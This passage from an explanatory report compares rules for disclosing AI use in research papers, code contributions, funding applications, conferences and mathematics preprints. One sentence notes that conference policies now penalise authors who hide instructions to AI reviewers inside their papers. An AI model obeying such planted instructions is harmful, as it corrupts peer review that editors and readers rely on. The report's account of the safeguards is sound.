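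These exclusions also leave out much of what readers need to know. The scheme covers only manuscript preparation, not AI that gathers or analyses data. For the example paper, an author could fill in the whole list truthfully and report only the polishing, which fits the first activity. The agent's 1,800 lines of analysis code are excluded as new code for research. The abstract screening is excluded because the scheme counts suggesting references for the reference list but not finding publications for use in the research. The list also has no place for the model's hypothesis.

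Two other schemes also cover the research itself. In GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy, 2025), researchers name the tasks they delegated to a model. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) describes GAIDeT's aim as replacing vague statements such as "ChatGPT was used to improve clarity". Weaver's Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework (2024) is a structured statement that identifies the tool and reports its use under headings such as conceptualisation, methodology, information collection, data analysis and interpretation. The statement is partly machine-readable, so someone could in principle search thousands of papers for those where AI had a part in the interpretation.

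Either scheme could cover all four uses of AI in the example paper, because the headings follow the stages of a study. But naming a task doesn't show how much of it the AI did. "Data analysis" would apply both to a model that suggested one statistical test and to an agent that wrote 90% of the code.

### Grading who was in charge

Scales of autonomy are meant to fill that gap by describing how far people directed the work. One from education, the Artificial Intelligence Assessment Scale, runs from no AI assistance to full AI integration. It sets out levels of AI use that teachers can permit in an assignment, so students can see which uses to avoid, but it was not designed to describe a finished piece of work.

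Hora and colleagues graded how much human involvement software projects require. Of the 281 policies they studied, 189 require a high level, meaning that contributors must be able to do things like understand, review, test and explain their changes. Six require a medium level, three accept full automation, and the rest give no level. The scale measures what people must do, which is more useful to a reviewer than the AI's share of the work, but a single grade combines several things a contributor must do.

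Xexéo's position paper separates these matters into six "facets", each with its own levels. It is about text, though its notation can also label a fragment of code.

| Facet | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Form: editing of an existing version | F0, no change | F4, restructuring of the whole |
| Generation: how the text came about | G0, written by a person | G5, a designed process of many steps |
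| Evaluation: who checked it | E0, no one | E4, independent or repeated checking |
| Intent: the purpose of the AI use | I0, none or unspecified | I4, help with ideas or argument |
| Control: who directed the work | C0, a person | C4, a largely autonomous process |
| Traceability: the record left behind | T0, none | T4, a record that outsiders can verify |

The Control scale measures the AI's autonomy. At C1, a person uses AI for narrowly limited operations. At C2, the person guides the AI with constraints and corrections. At C3, the AI produces most of the content and the person mainly selects or approves it.

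Because a text's origin and its review are separate facets, a paragraph can be rated as AI-generated and fully reviewed (G3, E3) or as written by a person and unreviewed (G0, E0). The hypothesis in the example paper would be I4 even if the researchers had rewritten every word of it, whereas counting the AI's surviving words would put its share at zero.

A higher Generation level doesn't mean that the AI did more, however. At G2, a person types a short request and accepts the result, while at G4 they question, correct and redirect the model over many turns. The AI's share of the thinking may well be larger at G2, so adding up the six numbers would be meaningless.

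Authors also have many grades to choose from. With six levels for Generation and five for each of the other facets, there are 18,750 possible combinations. The three-facet core that Xexéo recommends for light use (Form, Generation and Evaluation) has 150. Xexéo warns that extra facets can bring inconsistency, fatigue and "false precision" if authors cannot reliably tell neighbouring levels apart. The paper's worked example is its author's grading of its own text, which doesn't show whether two people would grade the same work alike. Until someone tests that, the levels are better used as a checklist of questions than as measurements.

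### One task under four schemes

The schemes are easiest to compare on a single task, so the table applies them to the 70 lines of the example patch that remain unchanged from the agent's draft. The three research schemes were not made for software patches, so the table treats the patch as part of a study.

| Scheme | What it records | Entry for the 70 lines |
|---|---|---|
| STM Association | Kind of help with a manuscript | None, because new code is excluded |
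| GAIDeT | Delegated task | Writing code |
| AID Framework | Use under each research heading | Probably "methodology", with a description |
| Xexéo | Level on each facet | G5, I3, C2 or C3; Evaluation and Traceability depend on the contributor |

The facets describe the AI's share of the work most fully, but two honest contributors could still rate the same work differently. One who remembers steering the agent would choose C2, and one who remembers accepting most of its output would choose C3. The Form facet hardly applies, since its levels concern spelling, grammar and style.

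Evaluation is the entry a maintainer should look at. The 70 lines are at E1, automated checks only, if the contributor ran the tests without reading them, and at E3 if she read them all. The percentages are the same in both cases, with the AI writing 83% of the first draft and 58% of the final version, but the maintainer's job is quite different.

### The Copyright Office's minimum

Some rules set a minimum amount below which AI use doesn't matter, instead of using percentages or levels. The US Copyright Office set such a minimum in its registration guidance of March 2023. Applicants must disclose AI-generated content in the work and briefly explain what the human author contributed. They must also exclude from their claim any AI-generated content that is more than "de minimis", a legal term for an amount too small to matter.

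In a public webinar that June, the Office explained how to apply the term. Applicants should ask whether the AI-generated part, taken by itself, would be creative enough for copyright if a person had made it. The Supreme Court set that bar very low in a 1991 case about a telephone directory. Almost any creative choice is enough, though an alphabetical list of names and numbers is not.

This test doesn't depend on the AI's share of the work. Seventy AI-written lines in a million-line program are 0.007% of it, but they are probably more than de minimis if a programmer could reasonably have written them in several ways. Whoever registers the program should then exclude them. A two-line check that any programmer would write in much the same way is probably de minimis. The duty to exclude AI-written code applies only to the person who applies for registration, so a volunteer who just sends in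 a patch doesn't have it. Applicants have some reason to comply, because a court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information that would have led the Office to refuse it.

The Office returned to the question of authorship in a 2025 report. As Xexéo summarises its position, protection depends on sufficient human authorship and control over the expression, and prompts alone may not be enough. The Office kept the duty to disclose and promised more guidance on registration.

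The Copyright Office's minimum works well for deciding who can own what. It is a poor guide for reviewers because it is based on creativity, and uncreative code can still be dangerous. A line that switches off a password check has no creative merit, so the Office would not need to know whether AI wrote it.

### Godot's fifteen lines

Godot's minimum does concern software quality. Godot (2026) announced in June that its maintainers could not keep up with pull requests, and that AI had made this worse by making changes quicker to write but no quicker to review. The new policy forbids contributors from using AI for "substantial pieces of code" and limits it to menial jobs such as code completion or find-and-replace.

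According to Indie Tooling's *GameMaker adopts Godot's rules for AI contributions* (2026), "substantial" in Godot's rules means large enough to put the engine's stability, maintainability or architecture at risk. Changes of 15 lines or fewer count as trivial, and maintainers judge anything larger case by case. GameMaker, a commercial game engine, adopted the same limit on 1 December 2026.

The limit applies to what AI may write, not to what contributors must declare. Godot requires contributors to disclose AI-authored code of any length, though its guidelines have exempted single-line code completion. The example patch is well over the limit whether one counts the 100 drafted lines or the 70 that survived. Its contributor would have to disclose the agent and hope that a maintainer was willing to judge the case, since maintainers may decline to review AI-assisted changes.

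Fifteen lines is a reasonable threshold for saving reviewers' time. A maintainer can read that much in a few minutes, and a contributor can be expected to explain every line. It also suits Godot's aim of training newcomers to become maintainers, because feedback on a long AI-written change teaches the contributor little if the model makes the revisions.

The limit fails as a measure of danger. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, disabled two lines in OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption, to silence warnings from a checking tool. Those lines supplied most of the randomness behind the secret keys it generated. For almost two years, Debian systems made keys from such a small set of possibilities that an attacker could compute them all in advance. No AI was involved, but an AI asked to silence the same warnings could easily propose the same change.

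The two-line change is far below the limit and adds no new code. Godot's definition might not cover it either, because the library didn't crash, was no harder to maintain, and kept the same architecture. The definition omits security, which a game engine also needs, since games open files and receive network messages from strangers.

Godot also asks contributors to split a pull request in two whenever they can do so without breaking anything. This is sensible advice, but it lets a contributor divide 60 lines of AI-written code into four changes of 15 lines each, all short enough to count as trivial under the limit.

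Godot has other protections against a short, harmful change, because a person must approve every pull request and the AI's part should already be declared. If another project used the same number as its threshold for declaring AI use, reviewers would not be told about AI's part in short changes, which they are most likely to skim. A project that sets a minimum should at least require declarations for all AI use in code that handles passwords, encryption, memory or files from outside, where a single line can do the damage.

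## Applying the rules of journals and research funders

Journals' rules depend on what the AI did for a paper, not on how many lines or words it wrote. The rules differ enough that a researcher who sends a rejected manuscript to a second publisher may have to add a declaration, move it or remove it. A single policy can also cover many topics. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal, 2026) compares 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals on 41 details, including their rules on data analysis, figures, references and peer review.

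Medical journals usually start from the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, or ICMJE (2026), which added a section on AI in January. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* recommends that anyone who uses AI in preparing, editing or reviewing a manuscript disclose the tool and its purpose. The committee names no exemptions, so this includes using a chatbot to fix commas. Each journal is left to write its own policy based on these principles. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) gave similar advice in 2023, asking authors to declare AI used for writing, images, or collecting and analysing data, normally in the methods section.

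Publishers have filled in the details differently, and the table compares six of them with the two advisory bodies. Elsevier's entry comes from its *Generative AI policies for journals*, and the entry for John Benjamins, a humanities publisher, comes from its *AI Policy*. The entry for PLOS, a non-profit publisher of open-access science journals, comes from *PLOS ONE's AI Policy*, a summary by Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks. Wiley's exemption comes from *Detailed Publisher Guidelines for Authors Using AI in Manuscript Preparation and Submission*, an older comparison by the editing company Enago, so authors should confirm it with the journal.

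| Body | Declare | Exempt | Where | Forbidden, for example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, January 2026 | Any use | Nothing named | Acknowledgements for writing help, methods for research use | AI as an author |
| COPE, 2023 | Writing, images, data collection and analysis | Nothing named | Methods or a similar section | AI as an author |
| Springer Nature, August 2026 | Any use, including copy-editing | Unclear for low-risk uses | Statement at the end, plus methods for research use | Most AI-generated images |
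| Elsevier, June 2026 | Substantive changes to text, and all research use | Basic spelling, grammar and punctuation checks | Statement before the references; methods for research use | AI changes to microscope images and scans that serve as evidence |
| PLOS, 2026 | Generating or revising content, or supporting the research | Language improvements, including rephrasing | Methods, acknowledgements or figure legend | Misrepresenting primary data |
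| Wiley | Use beyond language refinement | Language refinement | Methods, acknowledgements or a disclosure statement | Uploading manuscripts under review |
| *Science*, January 2026 | Drafting text | Editing for clarity, gathering references | Acknowledgements and methods (2023 rule) | AI-generated figures |
| John Benjamins, November 2026 | Editing, rewriting, code, images, data analysis | Spelling and grammar, formatting references | The article and the covering letter | Presenting AI-made work as human research |

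All eight refuse to accept AI as an author and ask researchers to declare when it helped with the research itself. They disagree mainly about AI help with language. *Science* has changed its position the most. Its 2023 ban covered any AI-generated text, but its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, wrote in January 2026 that authors could use a model to edit for clarity or gather references without declaring it.

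Elsevier has loosened its rules too. In 2023 it let authors use a model to improve readability and language, and now it also lets them use one to summarise literature, look for research gaps and generate ideas. Under its policy, authors who write analysis code with AI describe this in the methods section, while those who use it only to tidy the code's presentation mention this in the statement before the references. A reference manager needs no declaration unless its generative features select or edit the references. Authors also need not declare specialist assistive technology that they use solely because of a disability, so they do not have to disclose the disability to readers.

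Publishers differ more on images. An author can make a schematic diagram with AI for an Elsevier journal and credit the tool in the caption. Springer Nature's *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* generally forbids AI-generated scientific diagrams but exempts flow charts and simple graphs.

Publishers also want the declaration in different places. JAMA Network, a leading group of American medical journals, revised its rules in August 2026 and requires authors to put the declaration in the acknowledgements, according to RheumNow, a rheumatology news site. *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning* notes that Frontiers asks for the prompts in the supplementary material, and that BMJ asks authors to consider adding a summary of what they gave the model, what it returned and how they reviewed it.

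### Springer Nature's green, amber and red

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and thousands of other journals, introduced a new framework in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) that classifies AI use by risk rather than by tool. It applies equally to authors, reviewers and editors.

Green covers AI help with expression, organisation or efficiency that does not influence scholarly judgement, such as polishing the language, suggesting a structure or removing duplicate data. The output should be easy to check and reverse, and should add no new intellectual content. Amber covers uses that may influence interpretation, such as recommending a statistical test, drafting explanatory summaries or comparing the results with earlier work. Authors may use AI in these ways if they verify the output, keep control and disclose the use. Red covers forbidden uses, in which AI replaces human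 judgement or authors conceal its use.

Springer Nature's rule on declaring AI use is loose at the green level. At amber, permission depends on disclosure. At green, the publisher permits the use and adds that "disclosure enhances trust and transparency", which an author could fairly read as a recommendation. But its guidance page also states that authors must declare any use, and that they should declare copy-editing with AI. This reverses *Nature*'s 2023 exemption for copy-editing. Authors who polish a paper with AI should therefore declare it, since doing so takes one sentence and the framework doesn't clearly permit them to leave it out.

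The levels are harder to apply than they look. Polishing is green and "extensive copy editing" is amber, but Springer Nature does not define where one becomes the other. Comparing methodological options is green and suggesting a method is amber, but a researcher who asks a model to compare two statistical tests will usually also be told which one it prefers.

Data cleaning is the most doubtful green example. The hospital researcher's script from the first section dropped patients with incomplete records, which is ordinary data cleaning. Suppose 20 of her 100 patients died, and records are incomplete for 10 of those who died and 5 of the survivors. Dropping those 15 patients lowers the death rate from 20% to about 12%. The script matches a green example but does not meet the green definition, because choosing how to handle missing data is a scientific judgement. Where the two conflict, authors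 should follow the definition.

At the red level, a declaration can decide whether a use is allowed. Two of the examples are passing off AI-generated hypotheses, analyses or conclusions as human work, and generating core research reasoning without disclosure. An author who openly credits a hypothesis to a model does neither, but still has to show that people remained in charge. Disclosure doesn't make it acceptable to fabricate data or hand a peer review to a model.

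The framework also relaxes the rules for reviewers. Under the older wording, preserved in the University of Edinburgh's *Here’s what the publishers exactly said about AI use*, reviewers were asked not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools. They may now use secure or institutionally approved tools, and "limited use of manuscript content" may be acceptable if the tool's data policies allow it. By contrast, JAMA Network told reviewers that same month never to enter a manuscript into an external AI platform, according to RheumNow.

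### New thresholds at PLOS and Oxford

PLOS moved in the opposite direction on copy-editing. An earlier version of its *Ethical Publishing Practice* required authors to report any contribution by AI tools to a study or an article's contents, in a dedicated part of the methods section or in the acknowledgements. Polishing changes an article's contents, so a careful author would have declared it. According to PLOS's *Research integrity and publication ethics*, the publisher gathered its AI rules for authors, reviewers and editors into one policy during 2026, clarified what authors must disclose and added a list of common questions. *PLOS Medicine*'s staff editors explained the changes to their authors on 2 December in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026).

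The updated PLOS policy requires authors to declare AI that generated or revised content for the submission and AI that supported the research. They do not have to declare using AI to improve language, including correcting grammar and rephrasing for clarity or conciseness. PLOS recommends declaring a translation but does not strictly require it. Manusights found no rule on using AI to format references or write replies to reviewers, and suggests that authors who are unsure email the journal.

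Authors who have to declare AI use must name the tools, describe how they used them and which parts of the work the tools affected, and explain how they evaluated the output. The last item is the most useful to reviewers, and it needs specifics such as "two of us rechecked 400 of the 4,000 abstracts" rather than just "we reviewed the output". PLOS also promises that a declaration will not count against a paper in review.

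Oxford University Press changed its guidelines in September 2026, after a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about what to disclose. The new guidelines cover books as well as journal articles, and authors should be transparent about "any significant use" of AI, according to Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*. "Significant" can refer to the amount of AI help or to its effect. Correcting the spelling in a 300-page book is a lot of help with little effect, while a single sentence that AI supplies for the conclusion may be the one that readers quote. An author who wants to be safe should declare anything that is significant in either sense.

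### Copy-editing or rewriting

Suppose an author writes, "Patients which received the drug was discharged earlier." If a model returns "Patients who received the drug were discharged earlier", it has corrected the grammar, and Elsevier, PLOS and John Benjamins would not require a declaration. If it returns "The drug shortened hospital stays", it has made the sentence shorter and clearer but added the claim that the drug caused the earlier discharge. Elsevier wants authors to declare substantive changes to sentence structure, and John Benjamins requires them to declare rewriting. At PLOS, the author could call the change rephrasing for conciseness, which is exempt, although a new causal claim is arguably revised content.

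The boundary between copy-editing and rewriting is the most disputed, partly because a single request for better English can produce both, and ten pages may come back with hundreds of edits to check. John Benjamins warns that authors who write in a language they don't know well may miss subtle changes of meaning, and advises them to have a highly proficient user check the manuscript. The authors who most need help with their English are therefore the least able to tell whether their text was copy-edited or rewritten.

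So many authors use AI to polish their language that requiring or exempting declarations of it will have large effects. If journals require them, the number of routine declarations will make the important ones harder to notice. If journals exempt polishing, many papers that now need a declaration will no longer need one, including some whose arguments AI has rewritten. However, an exemption will also give reviewers less opportunity to mark down authors who write in a second language.

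Disciplines also value wording differently. Readers of a laboratory study can compare each claim with the data, whoever phrased it, but philosophy has no data to compare with. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* adopted a restrictive policy in October, and BJPS (2026) justifies it by saying that philosophy is "conducted by persons, for persons" and aims at understanding, not only at true conclusions. On that view, finding the right wording is part of the author's work. Humanities editors don't all want strict rules, however. Some respondents to a consultation by the publisher Open Library of Humanities thought that a blanket declaration for any AI tool would be a problem, and some preferred to ask whether AI created the research or assisted with it, according to its *AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report* (2026).

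PLOS's exemption is probably the better rule for experimental science, where the results limit how much polishing the language can change a paper's claims. It is a poor fit for philosophy or literary studies. Translation is harder to exempt in any field, because the author may not read the published language well enough to take responsibility for the text. Elsevier requires authors to declare translations and wants someone who understands both languages and the science to check them.

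The *Journal of Science Communication* (JCOM) exempts routine editing, including translation, from its AI declaration. According to JCOM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, authors who used AI only for these tasks should state that they used no AI-based tools in preparing the manuscript. An author who translated an entire paper with an AI model would therefore have to make a false statement to comply. A journal with such an exemption could instead have authors write "We used no AI that this journal requires us to declare," which would be true and just as short.

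### Reporting AI in the research itself

Many publishers ask authors to describe research use in the methods section without listing what the description should contain. For medicine, the GAMER statement (Generative AI tools in Medical Research), which *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* published in 2025, fills some of that gap. Fifty-one experts from 26 countries took part in its development, mostly by rating proposed items over two rounds until they agreed on a list. The checklist has nine items:

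- a general declaration of whether the researchers used generative AI
- the tool's specifications, such as its name and version
- the prompting techniques
- the tool's role in the study
- any new AI model that the researchers developed
- the sections of the manuscript that AI helped to write
- how the researchers verified the content
- how they protected private data
- how the AI use may have affected the conclusions

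Only one of the checklist's nine items is specifically about writing, so if the example paper were a medical study, reporting that a model polished the text would not be enough. For the abstract screening, the authors would give the model and version, list the inclusion criteria in the prompt, and state that the model made the first decision on all 4,000 abstracts. Under verification, they would report that 400 abstracts were rechecked and describe any disagreements. Privacy would be a minor concern because the abstracts are already public, but a serious one if the model had read patients' records.

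The question about conclusions is the hardest to answer honestly, and few journal policies ask it directly. The authors would have to consider whether a wrongly excluded study could have changed their result, which they could test by rechecking the excluded abstracts closest to the borderline. GAMER helps authors report AI use but doesn't require them to do so unless a journal adopts it. Expert agreement about what to report also isn't evidence that the reports help readers find errors.

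### The example paper at four publishers

Springer Nature, Elsevier, PLOS and John Benjamins would set different requirements for the example paper. The table assumes that the paper suits all four publishers.

| AI use | Springer Nature | Elsevier | PLOS | John Benjamins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished text | Declare, though the use is green | Declare, unless the model made only basic corrections | Exempt | Declare, unless the model corrected only spelling and grammar |
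| 1,800 lines of analysis code | Methods, with a pointer in the end statement | Methods | Declare | Declare |
| One of three hypotheses | Declare; hiding it is red | Declare | Declare, and adopt it as the authors' own | Declare |
| Screening of 4,000 abstracts | Methods; probably amber | Methods, in reproducible detail | Declare, with the checks | Declare |

The polishing is the only use that any of the four exempts. The model worked on all the text, so it almost certainly restructured some sentences, and the authors would have to declare the polishing at Elsevier and John Benjamins but not at PLOS. A reader who compared two papers by the same team, one at PLOS and one at Springer Nature, might wrongly conclude that the team had used AI for language in only one of them.

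PLOS's rules raise another problem for the hypothesis. Articles there should report the listed authors' own work and ideas, and the earlier wording of PLOS's policy named hypotheses specifically. Taken literally, the rule would exclude a hypothesis proposed by a model, even if the authors declared it openly. A more sensible reading is that the authors must have weighed the hypothesis and be ready to defend it. They should describe both the model's suggestion and their reasons for adopting it.

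Under John Benjamins' rules, authors include specialised research software that contains AI in their description of the methodology and need not disclose it separately. A team that screened abstracts with a dedicated program would mention it there, whereas a team that used ChatGPT would need a disclosure statement in the article and the covering letter, even though the risk of missing a relevant study may be the same.

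The placement rules can scatter information across a paper. At Springer Nature, the authors would explain the code and the screening in the methods section. They would also add a statement at the end of the paper that mentions the polishing, directs readers to the methods and accepts full accountability. At PLOS, one paragraph in the methods section could cover everything.

### Funders

Funders see a project first as a proposal and later as published results, but the European Commission wrote its *Living guidelines* mainly for the conduct of research. The fourth version, from October 2026, is non-binding, and any specific legal or policy requirement takes precedence over it. The Commission describes its recommendations as existing expectations applied to AI, not new requirements. Under its principles, researchers should first consider whether AI is the right tool for the task. They remain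 accountable for the work, must protect confidential material, and need to disclose their use of AI to keep others' trust.

In the May 2026 version, the European Commission set out the threshold in more detail, asking researchers to report the tools they had used "substantially". Basic editorial support did not count as substantial use, but interpreting data, reviewing the literature, finding research gaps and developing hypotheses could. The Commission also asked researchers to discuss the tools' limitations and possible biases, and to share prompts and outputs where relevant. Anyone who used AI to detect plagiarism or invented references was also expected to disclose it.

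Under the May text, researchers were to report AI use that meaningfully shaped their results according to their journal's guidelines or their discipline's standards. In the example paper, the authors could follow the Commission's advice by reporting AI use only for the code, the hypothesis and the screening, but a Springer Nature journal would also want the polishing reported.

American funders have taken quite different approaches to AI use in proposals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, announced in July 2025 that it would not consider applications to be the applicants' original ideas if AI had substantially developed them or any of their sections. The notice limits AI's role instead of asking for a declaration, so admitting heavy AI use would not make an application acceptable. If NIH discovers such use after making an award,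 it may refer the case for a research misconduct investigation and stop the funding. NIH also capped each lead researcher at six applications a year, after some had submitted very large numbers.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of basic science, makes declaration voluntary. In a December 2023 notice, it encouraged applicants to state in the project description whether, how much and in what way they used generative AI to develop the proposal. In Britain, a group of funders including Wellcome, a large medical charity, agreed in September 2023 that applicants should acknowledge any AI output in a funding application.

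NIH's stricter line makes some sense for proposals. A journal's reviewers can test a hypothesis against the results, wherever it came from. A funder has to judge applicants partly by the quality of their ideas, and an impressive plan written by a model is weak evidence that they could carry it out. But the word "substantially" makes the NIH rule hard to apply. If the researchers in the example paper had applied for funding before starting, one of their three hypotheses would have come from the AI. That probably wouldn't make the whole application AI-developed, but it might if the section on aims contained little else. At NSF they could explain the model's part in a sentence, and under the British statement they should, but at NIH they would have to decide for themselves whether a third of the ideas is too much.

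## Applying the rules of conferences and of mathematics

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at annual conferences, which review full papers much like journals do. Each conference sets its own rules for authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi checked 65 leading conferences, finishing in May 2026, and found that 35 had a rule on declaring AI use. The proportion was the same for conferences about AI (7 of 13) as for those in other fields (28 of 52).

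Twenty-nine of the 35 conferences with a policy borrowed closely from a professional society. Twenty-one drew on the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), seven on the engineering body IEEE and three on the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), including two that drew on both ACM and IEEE. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) also has a policy, but none of the 65 conferences, including AAAI's own, pointed to it.

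The societies introduced these policies in early 2023 and have since revised them one to four times. The revisions were minor, such as new guidance for reviewers or penalties for authors who hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. None of the four societies specifies which details a declaration should contain.

Under ACL's 2023 policy, what authors should declare depends on how new the model's contribution was. They may use a model to polish their own wording without declaring it. If a model writes routine text, such as a summary of a well-known technique, they should specify where and show that they checked it. If it suggests an idea that would have earned a human colleague an acknowledgement, ACL advises them to acknowledge the model and look for earlier sources of the idea. ACL discourages papers in which a model supplied both the new ideas and the new text, since a person who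 did that would be a co-author.

ACM's rule instead depends on whether AI created any of the content. Authors must fully disclose AI-generated text, tables, graphs, code, data or citations, but need not mention help with the grammar of their own sentences. Authors who are unsure should disclose the use. AAAI and IEEE have more open-ended rules. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi, they require disclosure of any use but give little guidance on when or where to disclose it.

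### ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML and arXiv

The three largest machine learning conferences differ on when authors must declare AI use. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model and encouraged them to do so in a separate section. NeurIPS also had a rule in 2026. Its 2025 wording required a declaration only when a model was an important, original or non-standard part of the core methods, and exempted writing, editing and formatting. ICML banned model-written text in 2023, except as part of an experiment, but Mohapatra and Pruthi found no declaration rule there in 2026. If ICLR rejects a paper, its authors can therefore delete the declaration before submitting the paper to ICML.

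Here is what four of these tests would mean for the example paper.

| AI use | ACL | ACM | AAAI and IEEE | NeurIPS (2025 wording) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished text | Exempt | Exempt | Declare | Exempt |
| 1,800 lines of analysis code | Unclear | Declare | Declare | Unclear |
| One of three hypotheses | Acknowledge the model | Unclear, so declare | Declare | Unclear |
| Screening of 4,000 abstracts | Not covered | Unclear, so declare | Declare | Declare |

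Screening is again hard to classify. A model that sorts abstracts produces no new ideas and hardly any text, so a test based on novelty would not require a declaration, and ACM's test covers it only through the advice to declare when in doubt. The NeurIPS wording fits this case best because screening is plainly part of the method.

Most computer scientists and mathematicians also post their papers on arXiv before peer review. Since 2023 arXiv has asked authors to report significant use of generative AI as they would other sophisticated tools, following the standards of their subject. The mathematics site The Aperiodical reports that authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a model generated. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will take them. The ban depends on whether authors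 checked the output, not on whether they declared using AI.

### Conferences for work done by AI

A few venues have instead invited papers done mainly by AI. The best known is Agents4Science, an online conference that James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues held in October 2025. Each paper had to have an AI system as its first author, with people in supporting roles, and AI systems did the first round of reviewing.

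The organisers asked for more detail about AI's role than most ordinary conferences do. Authors graded the split between human and AI work separately for four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. The four grades ranged from at least 95% human work to almost entirely AI work, with a dividing line at 50%. Authors also had to describe the limitations they had noticed in the AI.

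Grading each stage separately shows when AI did the analysis alone, even if a person had the idea, but the percentages still depend on what people count. In the example paper, the model made every first screening decision, so counting first decisions puts screening in the top grade. People rechecked a tenth of the abstracts, so counting only the decisions the model made alone gives 90%, which is one grade lower. Authors who want to show what their AI system can do also have a reason to understate their own help, so a grade of "almost entirely AI" deserves as much suspicion here as a claim of light editing does at a journal.

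Agents4Science received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist, assessed some of them and thought they were technically correct but neither interesting nor important. She was judging the AI systems of 2025, and later work in mathematics is a reason to revise her view.

### How many mathematicians declare AI use

In 2026 AI began to supply central ideas and entire proofs in mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that a language model can now produce a decent result, and sometimes an excellent one, within an hour with little or no human help. Mathematicians had never needed methods sections, because a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, but many are now writing something like them for the first time.

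The share of preprints that acknowledge AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, published by the research group Epoch AI. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, as Quanta Magazine (November 2026) reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

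For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) opened all 152 papers that appeared on arXiv in classical analysis and representation theory during one week in September.

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 56% |
| No AI used | 6 | 4% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 35% |

If every statement is true, 61 of the papers, or 40%, used AI. The real share could be as high as 96%, because only six papers contain a null declaration, an explicit statement that the authors used no AI. De Bie wrote to every paper's authors, and several promised to add a statement when they revised. Others refused to name the model they had used.

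De Bie advises authors to specify which models they used, for which theorem or lemma, and whether the models explored, proved or reviewed. He also wants authors to disclose money or early access from AI companies. He warns against the word "proofreading", which can mean fixing the English or looking for gaps in the argument. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, agrees that authors should describe what the AI did but would normally leave out the product's name, which he regards as advertising. Naming the model, as De Bie advises, is more useful if the model later turns out to be faulty.

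### Who gets the credit

The mathematicians' main joint statement on AI is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and thousands of mathematicians have signed. It recommends that every paper include a section on tools and computing resources, covering ordinary mathematical software as well as language models. Under the declaration, human authors alone are responsible for correctness and citations, and only they should receive credit. If they cannot trace where an AI's idea came from, they should say so in the paper.

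The rule that only people can receive credit is the contested part of the Declaration. Some mathematicians declined to sign because they would name an AI system as an author if it had produced a valid proof, according to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. Michael Harris, who writes the blog and helped draft the Declaration, defends the rule as a political position that does not follow from any abstract definition of an author. This defence is candid, but it gives people who don't share the politics little reason to accept the rule.

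The companies whose models find the proofs do not follow it. Quanta reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. A company, unlike a model, can at least declare a conflict of interest and publish a correction, but its name doesn't show which of its staff chose the problem or read the proof. Naming Claude gives readers a better idea of where the proof came from but leaves nobody to answer for it. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, rejects AI authorship for that reason and holds that scientists who use an agent must oversee it, disclose its contribution and answer questions.

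Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, proposed a compromise on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) after OpenAI announced a result that an internal model had found. He argued that a model becomes a tool once the company releases it. A researcher who then solves an open problem with it, even with a single prompt, should disclose the model's role but need not list its makers as authors. The compromise is practical because outsiders cannot use an unreleased model, and its makers have done whatever human work there was. However, the same proof from the same model could have the company as its author before the release and a lone professor afterward. Readers could tell only from the declaration that the two papers were produced in nearly the same way.

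### The case for a mandatory, detailed declaration

In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require detailed accounts of AI use. He had just served on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, which received about 50% more papers than it expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers he handled were poor and relied heavily on AI. Only half of those were easy to spot. One of the others received positive scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance. SODA promises only that reviewers will read the first ten pages of a paper, excluding the abstract and references, so authors can hide weak proofs in the later pages.

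The people who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it. They wanted to find out whether AI-generated papers could get past human referees, and they planned to use the referees' comments to train their system.

According to Mohapatra and Pruthi, SODA had no declaration rule for 2026. It introduced one for 2027, which Kretschmer thought too vague to be useful. Authors who broke the rule were rarely disciplined, and few well-meaning authors gave enough detail to help a reviewer.

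His experience supports detailed rules more strongly than mandatory ones. A longer form will not stop people who submit papers they haven't read, and Kretschmer accepts that declarations would not solve everything. But a precise question helps when authors are honest, because a referee can see from an answer such as "a model wrote the proof of Lemma 7, and one of us has checked it up to the last case" which part needs the most careful checking. A precise rule also makes a false answer easier to punish, since authors can't claim they misunderstood it.

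Kretschmer follows his own advice in the essay. He names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists what it did, including finding legal precedents and reminding him of words he could define but not recall.

### When a computer has checked the proof

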